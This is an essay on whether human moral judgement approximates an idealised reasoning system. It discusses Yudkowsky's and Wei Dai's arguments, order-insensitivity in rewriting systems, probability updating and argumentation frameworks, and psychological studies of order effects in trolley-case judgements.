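# Does human moral judgement approximate an ideal reasoning system?

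## What does it mean to say that moral judgement approximates an ideal reasoning system?

One proposal in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true, compares moral judgement with arithmetic. Someone adding a long column of figures may forget to carry a digit and get the wrong total, but they are still doing addition. According to the proposal, someone thinking about right and wrong is likewise carrying out an ideal form of reasoning imperfectly, and their moral judgement is mistaken when it differs from the result the ideal reasoning would give. If that is true, moral opinions can be wrong in a fairly ordinary sense, even though nobody observes moral facts in the world, and careful reflection can bring people closer to the right answer. Otherwise, "mistaken" must mean something else in ethics, or may mean very little.

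Philosophers have long appealed to ideal observers and ideal deliberators. The comparison with computation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, who developed it in a series of blog essays in 2008. Four years later, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised the doubts discussed here on LessWrong, the community blog that grew up around those essays.

### The calculator and the pebbles

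Yudkowsky described morality as an "abstracted idealized dynamic", meaning a process of reasoning considered apart from any particular brain that carries it out, and free of that brain's mistakes. His main illustration is a person who counts 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle of pebbles and 103 along the other, then goes home and, without any new information, works out that the rectangle holds 1,957. The two counts already determined the total, but the person did not know it until they multiplied. Moral thought sometimes works this way too. Someone watches a master whip a slave and sees nothing wrong, then goes home, imagines being the slave, and concludes that slavery is wrong.

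The calculator example also applies to agreement. Anyone who knows that two calculators have the same circuits can predict that they will show the same product, and the same is true of a hundred calculators that each multiply by a different method. Yudkowsky thought that people who reflect separately on a moral question agree more often than they would by chance, although disagreements get more attention. He took this as a sign that they are asking similar questions. He also noted that morality can share a property with multiplication without being a kind of multiplication.

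Suppose a cosmic ray strikes a transistor and a calculator shows 1,959 instead of 1,957. Every particle in the machine obeyed the laws of physics, so the display is an error only relative to the question the user had in mind. The user cannot make one trusted calculator the standard, because any calculator might be faulty. If each of a hundred calculators errs one time in ten, their majority is excellent evidence. Provided that the faults are independent, the chance that half or more fail on the same calculation is below one in a billion billion. But the majority does not make 1,957 the product, because the standard is an idealised calculation that no physical device is guaranteed to get right.

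A reader objected at the time that multiplication has an outside check which morality lacks. Anyone who doubts the calculators can lay out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and count them. For moral questions, we can only consult more calculators, and if nine in ten of them showed 1,967, we would have no other way to find the fault. This is a good objection, and it limits what agreement can prove, since a shared fault produces agreement as readily as a shared grasp of the answer. But the claim is still meaningful, because an idealised sum could exist without pebbles to check it against, even though people would be less sure what it was.

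Yudkowsky used the same picture to distinguish kinds of disagreement. Bob and Sally are defusing a bomb and consult a procedure they both call "Enamuh". Bob thinks its output is "cut the blue wire", and Sally thinks its output is "cut the brown wire". One of them may have misapplied the rules or be wrong about the wiring, on which the output depends. Or they may be using the name for two different procedures, in which case they are answering different questions, and the only mistake they share is thinking the question is the same.

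### A fixed question

The philosopher Toby Ord summarised the view for Yudkowsky in one line, saying that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky (2008) rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, for a reason that shows what kind of ideal he had in mind. When someone presses 2, + and 3 on an ordinary calculator, it computes 2 + 3. A device that instead computed what it would itself display when someone pressed those keys could display anything, and its answer would be correct. Yudkowsky thought that people are like the ordinary calculator. Someone who wonders what to do is not asking "What will I decide?", because then any decision would be right as soon as they made it.

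Yudkowsky came to this view by thinking about artificial intelligence. Imagine a machine that scores outcomes by how much of a thing exists and how strongly its programmer wants it. Twenty units of something the programmer wants weakly score 20, and thirty units of something the programmer wants strongly score 60. If the weakly wanted thing is scarce, the machine scores highest by making the programmer crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. People do not think that future is good. Yudkowsky's explanation is that they are asking a fixed question, roughly "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and around a thousand further things, and changing what they want would not answer it. They cannot write the whole question down, but it is built into them, as a sum is built into the circuits of a calculator that cannot inspect its own transistors.

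An *idealisation* of a reasoner is a reasoning system free of that reasoner's errors and limits. An *idealisation procedure* is a process for turning an actual reasoner into an ideal one, such as giving someone full information and time to reflect, which is close to what Ord's summary describes. A person *approximates* an idealisation when their judgements mostly match its verdicts and the mismatches are slips caused by things like haste, fatigue or poor memory. *Reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls brought into moral philosophy, is the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. This definition allows that one person could reach several different equilibria. Yudkowsky's idealised question should have its answer whether or not anyone ever reaches it, just as 19 × 103 equalled 1,957 before anyone did the multiplication.

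On one reading, the proposal is trivial. A brain is a physical system, so some algorithm presumably describes what it does when a person thinks about fairness. Dai (2012), in *Morality Isn't Logical*, accepted this but pointed out that mathematics and literary criticism would then be "logical" in the same way. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) made a similar complaint in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, after a reader told him that an algorithm is just a step-by-step procedure for reaching a conclusion. He replied that using the word so broadly requires only that people be clear about what they mean, and adds a show of rigour. The trivial reading also leaves no room for error, because an algorithm that describes everything a brain does also describes its mistakes.

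The substantive reading adds that there is a system that moral reasoning tracks, and that judgements are correct or incorrect by comparison with it. In an exchange under Pigliucci's essay, a reader remarked that people's moral judgements shift with things as trivial as the smell of the room. Pigliucci answered that they do, but ought not to. He was assuming the substantive claim, that judgements have a standard to meet which smells do not affect. Saying that people ought to meet a standard does not establish that it exists.

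### Dai's challenge

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *By Which It May Be Judged* (December 2012), where he compared judging the world with multiplying two heaps of apples. If a heap of 2 and a heap of 3 are on a table, their product is 6, although nobody would find a 6 by grinding the table to dust. He held that judging an act likewise means comparing it with a logical object that is not in the universe. In his main example, three people come upon a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. One wants all of it, one thinks equal thirds are fair, and one thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everybody's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky argued that, with nothing else to consider, fairness reduces to the mathematical operation of dividing the pie equally.

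Dai's post was a brief reply to this. Dai described a system of logic as having a notion of proof and a way to check, with high confidence, whether an argument is a proof. If the system is consistent, anyone who has checked a proof can accept its conclusion without worrying that someone will later prove the opposite. But people constantly produce moral arguments that other moral arguments reverse or call into question. Dai therefore thought that moral reasoning plausibly lacks the features that make logic dependable. One very basic feature is that a person who meets the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, will not end up with an entirely different set of conclusions. For all anyone knows, someone reasoning about fairness "may just be taking a random walk" from one conclusion to the next.

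In a random walk, chance decides each step and nothing draws the walker towards a destination. Dai raised the serious possibility that moral thought works this way, but did not claim to know that it does. One commenter replied that the walk is surely weighted, because better arguments have more influence, and that the same holds for all beliefs. That may well be right, but weighting supports the comparison with arithmetic only if it leads to the same place from every starting point. If there are two valleys, a walker who always tends downhill will still end up in whichever one the early steps favoured.

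Pigliucci made two objections to Dai's argument. The first was that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, for which mathematical proof is the wrong model. The second was that people often dispute climate change and evolution without changing the facts. Both are reasons not to infer too much from disagreement alone. They are weaker against the worry about order and mood, because a careful inductive reasoner should not reach opposite conclusions when the same evidence is presented in a different order. Pigliucci mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and regarded ethics as applied logic, but thought that logic needs axioms and that in ethics human nature has to supply them.

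In the discussion under Dai's post, another reader offered a syllogism: every lie is forbidden, this act would be a lie, so this act is forbidden. The argument is valid whatever mood anyone is in, but the difficulty is in how people come to accept or drop a premise like "every lie is forbidden" when someone describes a case in which lying would save a life. Dai made much the same distinction elsewhere in the thread, suggesting that the reasoning people use to make a loose concept exact is different in kind from the reasoning they then apply to the exact concept.

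In the strongest reply to Dai, a commenter argued that moral thinkers today may be in the same position as the Pythagoreans, who reasoned badly about numbers. The Pythagoreans lacked clear definitions and disagreed over whether irrational numbers exist, but arithmetic itself was not confused, and Euclid later put the subject in order. Dai accepted that the comparison might hold. He claimed only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so may turn out to be impossible. He also thought there was less to guide the search than in decision theory, the study of rational choice, where it is reasonable to expect the right definition to be simple. Human values may be irreducibly complicated. His view had not changed much in a more recent comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he wrote that problems of this kind seem to need a breakthrough in understanding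 how people ought to deliberate about philosophical topics such as values, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

Yudkowsky joined the thread and conceded more than his slogan might suggest. He said that his own moral arguments mostly appeal to reasons he hopes his listeners share. He claimed that those reasons have an exact description, as would any idealised version of them, but he did not claim to have given morality such a description. Dai asked whether this meant that some algorithm describes how people think about morality, which is the trivial reading again, or that people's reasons amount to axioms of a consistent system, which goes well beyond what anyone knows.

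### Two conditions

Dai stated his doubt most precisely in a comment on another of his December 2012 essays, using the pebblesorters from Yudkowsky's 2008 fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. These creatures care about making heaps of the correct size. The sizes they end up accepting are prime numbers, although they have no concept of primes. They quarrel over sizes, and arguments can change their minds. Some of them favoured heaps of 1,957 pebbles until another pointed to 103 and 19, which multiply to 1,957, and even a stubborn opponent then gave way.

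Readers of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* disagreed over whether the story makes all intuitions about correctness arbitrary. One can accept that caring about primes is arbitrary from the outside and still hold that a heap of 1,957 pebbles is definitely the wrong size given what the pebblesorters care about. The second claim is the one that matters for the comparison with morality.

A commenter arguing with Dai used the pebblesorters to defend Yudkowsky. Humans can tell from the way these creatures argue that they are concerned with primality, just as they can tell what mathematicians mean by Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We don't learn what mathematicians mean by bombarding them with arguments and seeing where their opinions settle, since a random stream of arguments might well lead them to the wrong answer. The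 commenter concluded that it should be possible to work out what people are approximating when they reason about morality, even if it is hard.

Dai answered that the inference works for pebblesorters and mathematicians because two conditions hold. First, the idealised system they are approximating is *well-behaved*; for instance, its conclusions don't depend on the order in which it considers arguments. Second, only one such system is close to their actual reasoning, so nobody has to choose which of several candidates they are approximating. (He allowed that even in some areas of mathematics, such as set theory, people still dispute what they are talking about.) He was unsure whether either condition holds for human moral reasoning.

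Dai also said that Yudkowsky seemed, at least at one point, to assume that hearing moral arguments in a different order would not lead a person to entirely different conclusions. Yudkowsky does not state this assumption in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, but he needs it to get from a single starting point to a single answer. He allows that people meet moral arguments which change their deepest values, and even arguments which change what they count as a moral argument, but he holds that all of this grows out of a fixed starting point. In multiplication, the rules for carrying digits do not change partway through working out 19 × 103. When a process rewrites its own rules as it runs, an early change can determine which later changes are considered, so a fixed starting point no longer guarantees a fixed result.

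### Error and disagreement without the conditions

Dai cited a pair of arguments as an example of moral reasoning that can run in either direction. Suppose Anna feels strongly about one suffering stranger she has met, but only mildly about the news that a million strangers are suffering. According to one argument, her feeling for the one stranger is sound, so she should multiply it by a million and give away most of what she has. According to the other, her feeling about the million is sound, so she should divide it by a million and conclude that the one stranger hardly matters. Both arguments assume that concern should grow in proportion to numbers, but they differ over which feeling to keep. Anna accepts the argument for multiplying before she hears the one for dividing, and by then she no longer trusts her mild reaction to the million, so the second argument does not persuade her. Ben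 starts with the same two feelings but hears the arguments in the opposite order, and he ends up giving nothing.

If both of Dai's conditions hold, and Anna and Ben share the one nearby system, they are disagreeing about the same question, and that system gives a single verdict on the two arguments taken together. Anna or Ben (or both) must have made a mistake, like a calculator that shows 1,959, and more thought might reveal who.

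Now suppose that no well-behaved system lies close to Anna and Ben's reasoning, so the order of the arguments would affect their conclusions even without any lapses of attention or memory. Anna can still make local mistakes, such as getting the number of sufferers wrong. But her ending up as a giver is not a mistake, and neither is Ben's ending up as a miser, because there is no conclusion that they should have reached regardless of order. Their quarrel reflects little more than the order in which each happened to hear the arguments. If they had heard them in each other's order, they would have swapped conclusions.

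Suppose instead that there are two well-behaved systems nearby. One keeps the strong feeling for the single stranger, and the other keeps the mild feeling about the million. Both are consistent and unaffected by order, and both fit what Anna and Ben had said and done before they heard the arguments. Ben is wrong under the first system and Anna is wrong under the second. It is not even settled whether they disagree or are using one word for two questions, as Bob and Sally may have been with Enamuh. Anna could still persuade Ben, but to say that she had corrected him, she would first have to pick one of the two systems as the one they had both been approximating.

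## What makes a reasoning system insensitive to the order of arguments?

We can describe a reasoner by a set of possible *states*, an *update rule* that takes a state and an argument to a new state, and a way of reading a *verdict* off a state. Write u(s, a) for the state that results when a reasoner in state s hears argument a. The reasoner is order-insensitive if, for every starting state and every finite set of arguments, all orderings of the set lead to the same verdict. For two arguments a and b, this means that u(u(s, a), b) and u(u(s, b), a) must give the same verdict. If these two states are identical for every s, a and b, then the reasoner is order-insensitive for finite sets of any size, because repeatedly swapping neighbouring arguments can turn any ordering into any other.

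Suppose the state is a number, and a positive number means "tell your friend the painful truth". One argument for telling has strength 8, and one against has strength −8. A reasoner who starts at 0 and adds up the strengths ends at 0 in either order. Another reasoner also starts at 0 but moves halfway towards each argument as it arrives. If she hears the argument for telling first, she goes to 4 and then to −2, and keeps quiet. In the other order she goes to −4 and then to 2, and speaks up. She is path-dependent because her rule gives more weight to later arguments, not because she is random or careless.

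The definition compares only verdicts, not whole states, so a reasoner can remember which argument came first and still be insensitive to order. Mood can be treated similarly, as a part of the starting state that did not come from any argument. A reasoner is independent of mood if changing its mood never changes its verdict.

### What the property does not guarantee

Order-insensitivity and consistency are separate properties, and a reasoner can have either without the other. A reasoner who keeps whatever she accepted first and rejects everything that conflicts with it will never contradict herself, but her views depend heavily on what she heard first. A reasoner who adds every claim he hears to a list and never crosses one out will end up with the same claims whatever order he hears them in, but they may well include both "lying is always wrong" and "lying is sometimes right".

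Order-insensitivity does not guarantee correct verdicts either. A reasoner who sides with whichever party offers more arguments, however bad they are, is order-insensitive. But if a set of arguments supports exactly one right answer, a reasoner who finds it in every order must be order-insensitive. So if there is a single right answer and order changes someone's verdict, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, though people disagree about whether moral questions have a single right answer.

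Order-insensitivity is also different from stability over time. If arguments of strength 3, −5, 4 and −6 arrive in turn, the reasoner who adds them up has running totals of 3, −2, 2 and −4, so her verdict changes with each new argument. She is still order-insensitive, because all four add up to −4 in any order. The reasoner who sticks with her first impression never changes her verdict, but it depends on which argument she hears first.

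A reasoner who ignores every argument is also insensitive to their order. Someone who says "keep quiet" whatever anybody tells them is both order-insensitive and consistent. Order-insensitivity is therefore worth having only if the reasoner also responds to arguments.

### Different routes to one end state

The most developed theory of this kind of property comes from the study of rewriting systems in computer science. A rewriting system is a set of states and rules for replacing one state with another, as when a student simplifies (11 + 9) × 6 to 20 × 6 and then to 120. A state to which no rule applies is called an end state, or *normal form*. Usually several rules apply at once and the system doesn't specify which to use, much as a person's beliefs don't determine which argument they will meet next.

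*Rewrite Systems* (Dershowitz and Jouannaud, 1990) introduces its subject with a game played on a row of black and white coffee beans. The player may replace a black bean and a white bean that are next to each other, in either order, with one black bean, or two neighbouring black beans with one white bean. The final row can depend on the order of moves. Suppose the row starts as white, black, black. If the player first merges the white bean with the black one beside it, two black beans remain, and these become one white bean. If the player first merges the two black beans, two white beans remain and no rule applies.

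If we add a fourth rule, which replaces two neighbouring white beans with one white bean, both routes end in a single white bean. Every game then ends in a single bean, whatever the player does, and its colour depends only on whether the number of black beans at the start was odd or even.

A system is *terminating* if no sequence of moves goes on forever. It is *confluent* if, whenever two sequences of moves lead from one state to different states, further moves can bring both to a common state. *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* (2026) states that a terminating system is confluent exactly when every starting state leads to only one end state. If a starting state led to two different end states, confluence would require a state reachable from both, but no move is possible from an end state.

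Max Newman proved in 1942 that a terminating system is confluent if it is *locally* confluent, which means that the states reached by any two single moves from the same state can both lead to a common state. This result, *Newman's lemma*, makes it unnecessary to check every pair of routes, which would be impractical in a large system. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* (Apt, 2004) gives a short proof. Suppose some state a has two different end states, one reached through a first move to b and the other through a first move to c. By local confluence, b and c lead to a common state d, which has some end state of its own. That end state must differ from at least one of the original two, so b or c also has two different end states. Repeating the argument from that state produces an endless sequence of moves, which contradicts termination.

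The termination condition is essential. Suppose a juror leans towards either mercy or punishment, and from either leaning she can switch to the other or settle permanently on the view she leans towards. Whenever two different moves are possible, the views they lead to can still be brought back together. For example, if one move settles her on mercy and the other leaves her leaning towards punishment, she can switch back from that leaning and settle on mercy. The system is therefore locally confluent, but it has two possible end states. The process must end if a person hears each argument on a finite list only once. But people return to old arguments, so the process may not end, and local confluence alone then doesn't guarantee that they will reach the same view regardless of order.

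The case of Anna and Ben, who started with the same two feelings about suffering strangers, can be described as a small rewriting system. Say that their concern is 10 for one stranger and 20 for a million strangers. The argument for multiplying replaces the 20 with 10 million, and the argument for dividing replaces the 10 with 0.00002. Either replacement makes concern proportional to the number of strangers, so the other argument then changes nothing. The system therefore has two possible end states, and the first argument applied determines the end state.

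Computer scientists have a way to repair such systems. As Dershowitz and Jouannaud explain, Donald Knuth found a mechanical test for confluence in terminating systems, based on the cases in which two moves overlap and making one rules out the other. When a system fails the test, the failure often suggests extra rules that would "complete" it, as the fourth rule completes the bean game. (Not every kind of system has such a test. The 2026 work on cycle rewriting shows that no algorithm can decide confluence for all systems that rewrite strings made from two symbols and arranged in a ring, even when every move shortens the string.) Anna and Ben's system could be completed by adding an argument that turns misers into givers, but one that turns givers into misers would work equally well. The direction is easy to choose in the bean game because the aim is to finish with as few beans as possible,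 whereas nobody has given Anna and Ben an aim that would settle the choice.

Reasoning about what to do can have the same structure. Apt's *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) studies procedures in which players of a game discard inferior options one after another, and equates order independence with having a unique end state. An option is *strictly dominated* if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. In any finite game, players can discard strictly dominated options in any order and finish with the same ones left. Apt notes that this can fail in infinite games. It can also fail in finite games if players may discard an option when some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. In the game below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

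| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle is never worse than Top or Bottom for the row player, and it is sometimes better than each. If the players discard Top first, Left becomes the inferior column, and discarding it gives the row player 2. If they discard Bottom first, Right becomes the inferior column, and discarding it gives the row player 1. Every step in both sequences looks reasonable, but the outcome depends on the order, even though the relaxed rule is only a little more permissive than the strict one.

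### Changing one's mind by degrees

People seldom find a moral argument decisive, so probabilities may be a better model than beans. Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule for revising probabilities after learning something for certain. In its simplest form, the reasoner multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the odds start at 1:1 and two pieces of evidence have ratios of 3 and 1/2, the odds go to 3:1 and then 3:2 in one order, and to 1:2 and then 3:2 in the other. The final probability is 60% either way.

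Conditioning on evidence gives the same result in any order, even when the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose two witnesses tell the same story because they agreed on it beforehand. The first report might multiply the odds by 3, whichever witness gives it, and the second then multiplies them by 1 because it adds no information. In general, conditioning on A and then on B gives the same result as conditioning on "A and B", which is the same proposition as "B and A".

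The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, now called *Jeffrey conditioning*, for experiences that change a probability without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of the sky that leaves someone half-expecting rain. If the experience changes the probability of E to q, the new probability of any hypothesis H is q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not-E). In general, the order of the experiences matters under this rule.

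*Bayes rules all* (Gyenis, 2014) gives an example in which it might rain and the film character RoboCop might get wet. Three possibilities each start with probability 1/3. Alice sets the probability of rain to 1/2, then the probability that RoboCop gets wet to 1/2. Bob makes the same two changes in the opposite order.

| | Rain, wet | Rain, dry | No rain, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
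| Alice, after setting rain to 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Alice, after then setting wet to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Bob, after setting wet to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob, after then setting rain to 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Alice ends up thinking that RoboCop has an even chance of getting wet, while Bob puts it at one in three. The order matters here because rain makes RoboCop wet, so each change alters the probability that the other one sets. If neither change did this, the order would make no difference.

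Hartry Field in 1978, and later the mathematician Carl Wagner, replied that Alice and Bob did not learn the same things. Alice lowers her probability of rain from 2/3 to 1/2, so whatever she saw halved her odds, from 2:1 to 1:1. Bob's probability has already risen to 3/4 when he lowers it to 1/2, so his odds fall from 3:1 to 1:1. He must have seen stronger evidence against rain, perhaps a clearer sky. *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (Wagner 2002) therefore represents the same learning by the same *Bayes factor*, the ratio of new odds to old odds, rather than by the same final probability. If Bob's two experiences have the same factors as Alice's, 3 for getting wet and 1/2 for rain, he ends up with her probabilities.

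Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* (2022) traces the point to Rudolf Carnap, who wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a final probability reflects all of a person's evidence, not just the newest piece. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) finds the same order dependence in a coarser system, which ranks propositions instead of giving them exact probabilities. It calls this kind of update "all things considered", and the order matters because each update reflects all the evidence so far.

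Field treated his version of the factor as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeated exposure to one stimulus would then push a probability towards 1, however weak the stimulus was. Wagner thinks Field's mathematics works without this interpretation. That seems right, since a person may learn nothing from a second look at the same patch of sky, in which case the second look has a factor of 1.

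The reply matters for moral arguments because people often describe an argument's effect as Jeffrey does, by the confidence it leaves them with, as in "that argument left me on the fence". Two people who say this after hearing the same argument may have changed their confidence by very different amounts.

But this reply would make every reasoner order-insensitive by definition if we used it whenever two people heard the same arguments in different orders and reached different views. We could always work out the factors afterwards, find that they differ, and conclude that the two had learned different things. To keep the property meaningful, we have to decide what counts as the same argument without looking at its effects, for instance by giving two people the same paragraphs to read. Suppose a paragraph doubles a reader's odds when it comes first and triples them when it comes second. This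 could be reasonable if the other paragraph changed its evidential value, as with the two witnesses, but then the factors should still multiply to the same total in either order, and if they don't, the reader is path-dependent.

### Rules with exceptions

Deductive logic is order-insensitive because the *deductive closure* of a set of premises, which is everything that follows from them, depends only on the set. The syllogism about lying has the same conclusion whichever premise comes first. New premises never remove old conclusions, even when the premises conflict. If someone accepts that every lie is forbidden and then adds that this particular lie is not forbidden, the closure in classical logic contains every statement, so the reasoner is still order-insensitive but no longer useful.

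People generally handle such conflicts by treating moral rules as having exceptions. Raymond Reiter's *default logic*, published in 1980, makes this kind of reasoning precise. A default is a rule of the form "if p, and nothing known rules out q, conclude q". Suppose Carla has promised to meet a friend, and on the way she comes across a stranger who needs help. She can't both help and keep her promise. She holds one default that people should keep their promises and another that people should help those in need, each unless something rules it out. The conclusion she draws from either default blocks the conclusion of the other, so she concludes that she should go to her friend if she applies the default about promises first, and that she should stay if she applies the default about need first.

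Reiter called each complete and stable set of conclusions an *extension*. Carla's defaults have two. Both are consistent, and each contains everything her defaults allow given the rest of the set. The facts and defaults alone determine both extensions, so order matters only when Carla has to settle on one.

She could avoid this by accepting only what both extensions contain. The order would then make no difference, but she could conclude only that she should do one thing or the other. She could instead rank her defaults, so that helping people in need always comes before keeping appointments. That would give her one extension and a definite answer, but the ranking is a further moral judgement that doesn't follow from either default.

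### Arguments that attack each other

Phan Minh Dung's *argumentation frameworks*, from 1995, leave out the content of arguments. A framework is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is *admissible* if its members don't attack each other and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. There are then several ways to decide which arguments to accept.

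The *grounded extension* is the cautious choice. It contains the arguments that nothing attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend by attacking all their attackers, and so on until there is nothing to add. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension. A *preferred extension* is a less cautious choice. It is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger one, and a framework may have several.

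Anna's argument for multiplying (M) and Ben's argument for dividing (D) attack each other, because each undermines the feeling on which the other relies. Both arguments are attacked, so the grounded extension is empty. But {M} is admissible, because M attacks D in return, and {D} is admissible for the same reason. These are the two preferred extensions. A reasoner who accepts the first argument she hears, and keeps it because it can be defended, will end up with the extension that contains the one she heard first. If somebody finds an argument that attacks D and that nothing attacks, the grounded extension then contains the new argument and M, and is the only preferred extension.

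Caution restores order-insensitivity, but different ways of being cautious can lead to different conclusions. Suppose we add an argument S, that Anna and Ben's two original feelings can both stand as they are, and an argument R, that they should revise at least one of them. M and D each attack S, and S attacks R. The grounded extension is still empty, because the procedure starts from unattacked arguments and there are none. The preferred extensions are now {M, R} and {D, R}. A reasoner who accepts only what all the preferred extensions share will accept R, because it can be accepted alongside either M or D, but a reasoner who uses the grounded extension will not. Both methods are order-insensitive, respond to arguments and avoid contradictions, yet they differ on whether to accept that Anna and Ben should revise at least one of their feelings.

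### Sorting the arguments first

Sorting the arguments first can make any path-dependent reasoner insensitive to their order. The modified reasoner removes duplicates, sorts the remaining arguments by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order by wording, and then runs the original reasoner on them from the same starting state each time. When a new argument arrives, it adds the argument to the collection, sorts everything again and starts over. The verdict depends only on which arguments are in the collection, because any two orderings of the same set are identical once sorted.

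The recipe keeps many of the original reasoner's strengths. If the original always ended in a consistent state, the sorted version does too. The sorted version also responds to arguments wherever the original did when given them in sorted order. Mood isn't a problem either, because the fixed starting state can include a calm mood.

But different sorting rules give different systems. With Anna and Ben, alphabetical order puts dividing before multiplying, so anyone who starts with their feelings becomes a miser. Reverse alphabetical order makes everyone a giver. The reasoner who moves halfway towards each argument keeps quiet if the rule puts the positive number first and speaks up if the negative number comes first. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, so there could be that many sorting rules, although many might lead to the same verdict.

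Mathematicians often sort things by convention, and it usually does no harm. Arkle and Polonsky (2026), in *A Formalization of Abstract Rewriting in Agda*, mention writing polynomials with their terms in a standard order, so that two expressions can be checked for equality by comparing their end states. Someone who writes x² + 3x + 1 and someone who writes 1 + 3x + x² use different conventions but agree about which polynomials are equal, whereas in Anna and Ben's case the convention decides whether they give their money away.

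Running the reasoner through every possible order and taking the majority verdict also removes sensitivity to order, and may seem fairer than a sorting rule. But it produces a tie with Anna and Ben, and it can lose the consistency that sorting preserves. Three arguments can be put in six orders. Suppose two of these orders lead a reasoner to accept both "this was a promise" and "promises bind", two lead her to accept only the first claim, and two lead her to accept only the second. She concludes "this binds me" only when she accepts both. Her views are consistent under each order. But four of the six orders support each premise and only two support the conclusion, so a majority verdict would have her accept both premises and reject what follows from them.

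So well-behaved systems are easy to find, and the first of Dai's two conditions is a real constraint only if the system must also be close to how the person actually reasons. Sorting arguments alphabetically seems absurd because nobody thinks a moral argument's spelling affects its strength. Putting general principles before particular cases, or the strongest arguments first, sounds more sensible, but these rules can also lead to different verdicts. How much the choice of rule matters depends on the person. If someone reaches the same verdict in nearly every order, then systems that sort their arguments by different rules will nearly always agree with each other and with the person. If Anna and Ben are typical, and each order is equally common, then a system that always multiplies first and one that always divides first will each match people's conclusions half the time.

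## How much does order change people's moral judgements?

An order-insensitive system can match a person closely only if that person would usually reach the same verdict if the order were different. Psychologists have tested something close to this, mostly with *trolley cases*, short stories about runaway trains that philosophers have argued about since Philippa Foot published the first one in 1967.

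In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, which stops it but kills him. In *Drop*, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Drop resembles Push because the victim's body stops the boxcar, and it resembles Switch because nobody has to touch the victim. People tend to approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing, although both acts kill one person to save five.

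### Philosophers and the trolley

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether training protects people from order effects. They showed pairs of cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. People who saw Push before Switch were more likely to rate the two acts as morally equal. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reported that 73% of the philosophers rated them as equal when Push came first, against 54% when Switch came first. Among those with PhDs in ethics, the figures were 75% and 50%.

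In other pairs of cases too, order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. One pair compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and another compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether the philosophers answered as they did because they had answered too quickly, or because many of them had never thought much about trolleys. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") through 4 ("neither good nor bad") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). The average ratings were as follows.

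| Case | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Order changed ratings of Switch the most. People who saw Switch first thought flipping the switch was slightly good, while those who had just judged Push or Drop thought it was slightly bad. As a result, 24% of respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

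Asking respondents to reflect did not reduce the effect of order. Half of them were told to consider, before answering, arguments for and against their initial view and how they would respond to variants of the case. A 15-second delay also stopped them from answering at once. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. The extra thought did change their answers, since only 39% of them rated the two cases alike, compared with 54% of the others.

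Philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem, had a stable opinion about it, or were experts on it showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the remaining philosophers. These figures don't show that studying ethics makes people more suggestible, because the comparison included only 99 specialists and was one of many that Schwitzgebel and Cushman made. The comparison between philosophers and non-philosophers is more secure, because its samples were large enough to reveal even a fairly small difference in the effect of order.

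### Which verdicts move

Order barely affects some moral judgements. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed in earlier research that people judge an act they normally accept more harshly right after judging one they reject. Judging an acceptable act first doesn't make them more lenient towards an act they normally reject. In a 2008 trolley experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, for example, 94% of participants found it acceptable to flip the switch when they judged that case first, compared with 78% when they had first considered pushing someone. Slightly under half accepted pushing in either order.

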